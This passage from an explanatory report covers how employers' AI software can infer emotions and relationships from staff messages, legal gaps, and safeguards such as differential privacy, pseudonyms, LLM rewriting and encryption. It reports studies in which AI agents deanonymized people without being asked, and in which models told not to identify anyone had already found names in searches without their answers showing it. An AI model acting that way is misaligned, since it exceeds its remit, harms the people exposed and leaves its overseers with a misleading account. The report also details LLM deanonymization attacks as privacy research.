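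| Federal Stop Spying Bosses Act | Concentrated on disclosure and uses of surveillance data, with no general ban on inferring emotions | Lapsed in January 2025 |

In *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026), Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center says there are "literally no rules of the road" for employers' electronic monitoring. This slightly exaggerates, given the state notice laws, but it is close to true for inference in most of the US.

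### Relationships are not emotions

Neither the AI Act's list of banned practices nor AB 1883 mentions relationships. A program that infers from staff email who outranks whom, who trusts whom or who is sleeping with whom does not appear to be inferring an emotion. In the EU, this gap is wider than the one for text. Software that inferred rank from voices in a meeting would probably fall outside the ban even though it used biometric data, because rank is not an emotion.

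Some labels, such as "Martin is losing patience with Dana", describe both an emotion and a relationship, so a Californian employer that stored this one would be taking a legal risk from January. A manager might learn much the same thing from "Martin and Dana work less closely than before", which doesn't name a feeling. Choi and colleagues' classifiers cover ten dimensions, of which power, status, knowledge, similarity and identity are even further from emotions.

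The EU's high-risk duties could still cover such a program if an employer used it to evaluate workers. From December 2027, the employer would have to tell Dana and Martin that it was using the program, but could continue to do so.

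## Technical safeguards: group reporting, pseudonyms, rewriting and encryption

The law lets employers draw many conclusions from written messages, so employees' protection often depends on how the employer sets up the software. An employer can show results only for groups, replace names with codes, or have a model rewrite messages before anyone analyses them. Encryption can prevent some readers from seeing the messages at all.

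### Group averages and the subtraction problem

Suppose software scores the mood of everyone in Dana's team from 0 to 10, but her manager sees only averages. All eight members together average 6.0. The manager then filters the dashboard to show only people at head office, which leaves out Dana, and the other seven average 6.5. Dana's score must be

8 × 6.0 − 7 × 6.5 = 48 − 45.5 = 2.5

OpenDP, a project that develops open-source privacy software, demonstrates the same attack on a person's income. The manager doesn't need a filter if the team changes. When Dana goes on leave, the manager can roughly estimate her score by comparing the team's averages before and after. If the other seven's average rises by 0.2 in the meantime, the estimate will be off by 1.4.

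Many systems refuse to report on groups below a minimum size, such as five. This stops the manager from asking for Dana's average alone, but not from comparing the average for the team of eight with the average for the seven people other than Dana. The system could also refuse any request that differs from an earlier one by only a few people, but it would have to keep track of every report that anyone had seen. Even a single average can reveal a lot if it is extreme. If a team of eight averages 0.4, its scores add up to 3.2, so nobody can have scored more than that.

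*Differential Privacy for Privacy-Preserving Data Analysis*, an introduction from the US standards agency NIST, says that averages protect people only when the group is large enough, and that attacks are possible even then.

Written summaries of a group's messages have similar problems. *Clio* (2024) describes Anthropic's system for summarising what people discuss with its chatbot. The system sorts conversations into clusters and discards those with too few accounts or conversations. A model writes the summaries with instructions to leave out private information, and a model then removes any cluster whose summary still contains some. In Anthropic's test on 5,000 conversations, very little private information remained at the end.

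*Urania* (2025) calls these protections heuristic, meaning they may work well but have no mathematical guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which studies extracting private information from such summaries, explains that one record can leak because an unusual conversation can change how the system forms the clusters or largely determine what a summary says. In a summary of a department's complaints, for example, a detail that only one person mentioned could identify that person.

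### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect what a system reports. A process M satisfies it if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every set of possible results S and every two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0.1, no result can be more than about 1.11 times as likely with Dana's real score as with any other score in its place. At ε = 1 the limit is 2.7 times, and at ε = 5 it is 148 times, which is not much of a limit.

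A system usually meets this condition by adding random noise to its results. The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity, the most that one person could change the result. *Differential privacy in statistical agencies* (2025) explains that the sensitivity of a sum is the gap between the highest and lowest possible values, which is 10 here. Dividing this by the size of the group gives the sensitivity of an average. One person can therefore change the average of a team of eight by up to 10/8 = 1.25 points, but the average of 200 people by only up to 10/200 = 0.05 points.

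The widely used Laplace mechanism adds noise whose average size is the sensitivity divided by ε. With ε = 1, the reported mood of Dana's team would be off by 1.25 points on average, and by more than 2 points about one time in five, so a manager could easily mistake an ordinary week for a crisis. For the group of 200, the average error would be only 0.05 points, which hardly matters.

The noise also makes the subtraction useless for finding Dana's score. To find it, the manager has to multiply the two averages by 8 and 7, which multiplies their noise as well. The result would be off by an average of 15 points on a scale that goes up to 10.

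However, NIST explains that the privacy losses from several reports add up, so an organisation has to divide a fixed total, its "privacy budget", among them. Without a budget, someone could request the same average many times and cancel out the noise. The table shows the average error if the total ε for a year is 1.

| Size of group | One report a year | Monthly reports | Weekly reports |
|---|---|---|---|
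| 8 | 1.25 | 15 | 65 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| 2,000 | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.26 |

More refined ways of adding up privacy losses somewhat reduce the noise needed for frequent reports. But an employer still can't get an accurate weekly mood score for a team of eight while giving its members strong differential privacy. A vendor that advertises differential privacy should therefore state its ε and the period it covers.

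It should also say whether the guarantee protects a person or only a single message. Dana may write hundreds of emails a month, so hiding the effect of any one of them doesn't hide her mood. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) raises this problem for chatbot data, where a user with several conversations can affect the statistics of several groups.

Hiding relationships takes even more noise. Suppose a company of 200 people publishes how many pairs of colleagues are on bad terms. Dana and Martin's relationship can change that count by only 1, so an average error of 1 is enough to hide it when ε = 1. But Dana could in theory be on bad terms with all 199 colleagues, so hiding all her relationships would take an average error of 199.

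Differential privacy limits what a report reveals about an individual, but not what it reveals about the group. If the report says the night shift is miserable, people will draw conclusions about everyone on it. The employer may also still have the individual scores it averaged. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* warns that the method doesn't necessarily protect stored data if someone hacks the server.

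An employer can avoid collecting accurate individual scores by having each device add the noise. For example, each employee's device could work out whether its user seems stressed and then toss a virtual coin. On heads it reports the true answer, and on tails it tosses again and reports "yes" or "no" at random. Nobody can be sure whether a particular "yes" is true, but the employer can still estimate the share of stressed people because it knows the odds of a random answer. The coin tosses would typically throw that estimate off by about 6 percentage points for 200 people and 31 for a team of eight.

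### Why removing names is not enough

Replacing names with codes, or blanking them out, stops a reader from recognising people at a glance. It also limits the damage from a leak if the organisation stores the list matching codes to names elsewhere. But a coded version of Dana's email would still mention the Harlow figures and the mistakes in March, and many of her colleagues might know who was working on those.

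Writing style can identify an author too. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes a method that measures features such as vocabulary, sentence structure and readability, which a language model then uses to judge whether two texts have the same author. Such methods rely only on the message itself, as *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023) points out, so a disposable email address offers little protection against them.

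*AIDBench* (Wen, Guo and Zhang, 2024) tested how well language models match texts by author. Its texts included Enron emails without senders or recipients. In a demanding test with newspaper articles, pairs by the same author were about different topics, and pairs by different authors were about the same topic. GPT-4 Turbo found about half of the true matches. When half of all pairs were true matches, 74% of the matches it reported were correct, compared with 45.5% when only a quarter were. Someone using such a model to trace an anonymous complaint could therefore easily accuse the wrong colleague.

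Newer models are better at identifying anonymous writers, and an employer would also have a short list of suspects and years of mail by known authors for comparison. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, a system matched people's LinkedIn profiles to their accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. When set so that 90% of its matches were correct, it found 68.3% of the accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55.2% among 89,000. These people had openly linked their two profiles, and although the researchers removed the links, they were probably easier to find than people who want to stay anonymous. The system also had each person's whole posting history, which is much more text than a single complaint.

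*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) uses 822 artificial interviews about work, which a model wrote from public facts about real people. Wen and Li tested several ways of protecting 143 interviews whose subjects at least one model had identified. Eleven of the 12 model set-ups could search the web.

| Protection | Subjects identified, average of all models | Subjects identified, most successful model |
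|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original removal of names | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Standard tool masks names, places and similar items | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| The same, then a paraphrase | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Small model removes the passages it judges most identifying | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| False details replace true ones | 34.2% | 56.6% |
| Instruction to the attacking model not to identify anyone | 21.6% | 58.0% |

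The standard tool gave little protection because it searches for particular kinds of words, and a job description combined with a project and a date can identify someone without any of them. False details worked better, but some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. An employer also couldn't use false details in a harassment investigation, which depends on accurate facts.

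These percentages don't apply to people in general, because Wen and Li chose interviews that models could already identify, and the people in them had all introduced themselves publicly on Reddit. Most office workers have a smaller public presence, but a colleague already knows many facts that a stranger would have to search for.

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, found that AI agents sometimes linked anonymous records to individuals without being asked to. A human resources officer who asks an assistant to find common themes in anonymous complaints might therefore learn a complainant's name without meaning to.

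Codes also leave the pattern of contacts intact. If "Person 17" writes to far more people than anyone else, she is probably senior, as the Enron studies suggest, and a colleague could quickly guess who she is.

### Having one model rewrite and another attack

A more thorough approach is to change every detail in a message that reveals a fact. Suppose someone writes that they were nine when the first iPhone came out and are now 25. Both details have to change to hide the person's age, because the second states the age directly and the first lets a reader work out the year of birth from the iPhone's release in 2007.

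Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, use two models to find and obscure such clues. The first tries to infer personal facts from the text and explains its reasoning. The second removes the clues behind those inferences or makes them vaguer. The process repeats on the new version until the first model can no longer infer the facts or a fixed number of rounds has passed.

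The researchers tested this method on comments by 426 Reddit users, using the same eight kinds of facts as in their earlier inference experiment. GPT-4 correctly inferred 86.7% of the facts from the original comments, and 66.3% after a commercial Microsoft tool had masked names, places and similar items. With GPT-4 as both attacker and rewriter, the rewriting method reduced this to 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five. Two rounds with the attacks protected the text better than five rewrites without them.

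The method was much better at hiding specific facts than general ones. After three rounds, GPT-4 named the right city in 1.3% of cases and the right country in 46.1%. GPT-4 sometimes still guessed correctly from a stereotype, for instance that someone discussing shades of lipstick was a woman. It is debatable whether a correct guess based only on a stereotype means the rewrite failed.

Fifty people judged how well each method kept the meaning of a separate set of artificial comments. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.73 for the rewriting method and 0.47 for the Microsoft tool. The rewriting method's score fell from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three, so the texts lost some meaning as privacy improved. The rewritten texts were much easier to read than the Microsoft tool's output, because they had no blanks.

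A text that keeps GPT-4 from inferring personal details may not stop a newer model, and messages can stay in storage for years while models improve. Staab and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no guarantee against a stronger attacker. They also left writing style out of the study, so a text that hides its writer's age and city may still be recognisable as hers by its style. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) argues that changing the text can reduce the clues available to an attacker but can't by itself prevent inference.

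The rewriting model also has to read the original, so if it runs on another company's servers, the user discloses the facts they want to hide. Staab and colleagues found that models people can run on their own computers still beat the Microsoft tool, but *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) warns that the method can ruin a text's usefulness when it relies on smaller local models. *GRASP* (2026) tries to solve this by training one model to rewrite the text, attack the result and judge it.

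### How well people protect their own messages

People find it difficult to judge what a language model can infer from a text. In Wang and Feamster's study, each participant read four short texts and judged which of eight facts a language model could infer from each. They recognised the right fact 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best with location, at 67%, and worst with occupation, at 21%.

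The researchers then told participants which fact the text revealed and asked them to rewrite it. Only 28% of their rewrites prevented the inference, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's. Rescriber, a tool designed to remove explicit personal details, prevented the inference in 24% of texts when it replaced the details with placeholders and in 12% when it made them more general. Both Rescriber figures count only the texts in which it found something to change.

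Most people paraphrased, which often changed the wording but left the clue in. One text mentioned that an MBA had opened doors "career-wise & personally". One participant hid the qualification by changing "MBA" to "my degree", but another deleted "career-wise" and kept the MBA. Leaving details out, generalising and being vague worked more often. The figures for each strategy come from a sample balanced between successes and failures, so they can be used to compare strategies but not to estimate how often each one works.

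People would probably do worse in everyday life, since nobody tells them which fact to hide. But they might try harder to hide their own secrets than a stranger's.

### When the clue is the point of the message

These experiments were about facts such as age and city, which a writer can often leave out without spoiling the message. Relationships are harder to hide. To hide that Dana defers to Martin, a rewriting model would have to remove her apology and her "could possibly". The result might be "Check the Harlow figures before Karen sees them", which Martin could find rude. It would also still suggest that Karen is someone to worry about, but if the model removed the mention of her, Martin wouldn't know why the request was urgent.

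Staab and colleagues recognise an extreme version of the problem, in which someone publishes an email address so that strangers can write to them. Hiding the address would make the text useless. Hiding the feelings in a love letter, a complaint or an apology would also make it useless. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) proposes hiding only what a message doesn't need for its purpose. That would work well for an email about a delivery that happens to mention a divorce, but it doesn't help when the purpose is to reassure, flirt or object.

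A writer can keep two versions of a message, sending the original to the recipient and a neutral copy to any outside service. For example, someone who wants a chatbot's help with a difficult email can change the names, illnesses and workplaces it mentions before pasting it in. This offers much less protection against an employer, who already has the original.

Dana could also have an assistant rewrite all her emails in the same bland style. A classifier would then learn less from her wording, but so would her colleagues, who rely on her tone to know when she is worried. Rewriting would not change when she sends messages or whom she sends them to.

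### What encryption hides, and from whom

With end-to-end encryption, the sender's device scrambles a message and only the recipient's device can unscramble it. The company that carries the message can't read it, and neither can anyone who intercepts it or breaks into the company's servers. Most email lacks this protection. Email providers usually encrypt messages between servers but can read them on arrival, so the provider or the customer who runs the account can analyse them.

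End-to-end encryption is a strong defence against a messaging service analysing message content in bulk. The service usually still knows who writes to whom and when, and the Enron and Facebook studies showed that this can reveal a lot.

Encryption also doesn't restrict what the recipient does with a message. Martin can take a screenshot of Dana's message, export the whole chat, or paste it into a chatbot and ask whether she is angry with him. Automatically deleting messages after a week makes this less convenient but doesn't delete any copies he has already made.

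An employer can often get around encryption on a work account or work device by holding a recovery key, requiring an archived copy of each message, or installing software that reads the screen. Whether a chat is private from the employer therefore depends on who controls the account and device at each end, and Dana can't check who controls Martin's.

An assistant on the sender's phone can likewise read a message before the phone encrypts it, and one on the recipient's phone can read it after decryption. If the assistant sends the text to a remote server for a summary, the company that runs the server may receive a readable copy. The messaging app could correctly label Dana's chat with Martin as end-to-end encrypted even while Martin's assistant passes on everything she writes.

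Running the model on the device avoids this transfer. This suits a tool that warns Dana that her own draft sounds angry, because neither the draft nor the warning needs to leave her computer. But it protects people only if the results stay on the device too. If the software keeps every message on Dana's laptop but sends her employer the score "2.5", the employer still learns what she most wanted to hide. Models that fit on a phone are also usually weaker, so they may make more mistakes.

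The main drawback of encryption is that it blocks welcome uses along with unwelcome ones. A bank can't supervise its traders' messages if it can't read them, and a messaging service can't search private chats for signs of suicide risk. Some people propose scanning messages on the device before encryption, but this would remove much of the reason for encrypting them. Victims of harassment can still report encrypted messages they receive, but this doesn't help those who are too frightened to report anything.

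### Rules for the people who run the software

Because an employer usually controls the accounts, the archive and the dashboard, employees also need rules about what it may do with them. In Germany, works councils, which are elected bodies that represent staff, have a legal say over technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. An agreement with a works council can specify what the software may infer, who sees the results and when the employer must delete them. This is better than asking each employee for consent, because the council can refuse without any employee having to object alone. However, it doesn't represent the customers and relatives whose messages are in the same mailboxes.

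An employer that says it measures mood only to help people should keep the results out of discipline, promotion and redundancy decisions. A written promise to do so is hard to enforce, because a manager who has seen a low score can easily act on it and give a different reason. Hiding individual scores from managers is safer, and having the software delete them as soon as it has calculated the group's average is safer still. An employer that wants to investigate threats can use a separate system with its own rules.

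Deleting old scores limits how many past averages someone can compare, and it keeps a bad month from counting against an employee years later. But it achieves little if the employer keeps the emails, because the employer can recalculate the scores, perhaps with a better model. Firms that must keep messages by law can still restrict who may search the archive and require a specific reason for each search.

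An auditor would need to examine what people asked the system as well as what it showed them. Each of the two averages for Dana's team looks harmless alone, and an auditor can see only from the log of requests that someone asked for both. When Wen and Li instructed models not to identify anyone, the models often left the name out of their answers, but in 37% of those cases they had already found it in a search. An auditor who read only the answers would have missed this. The logs also record who was curious about whom, so they too need protection and a deletion date.

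Experiments like these test software and can't show whether an agreement or an audit changes how managers behave. The Lazio Region and H&M cases suggest what happens without firm limits, but neither shows that a staff agreement would have prevented the misuse. An employer could test some of its own rules, for example by asking an outsider to try to recover a deleted score from the backups or work out one volunteer's score from the team reports.
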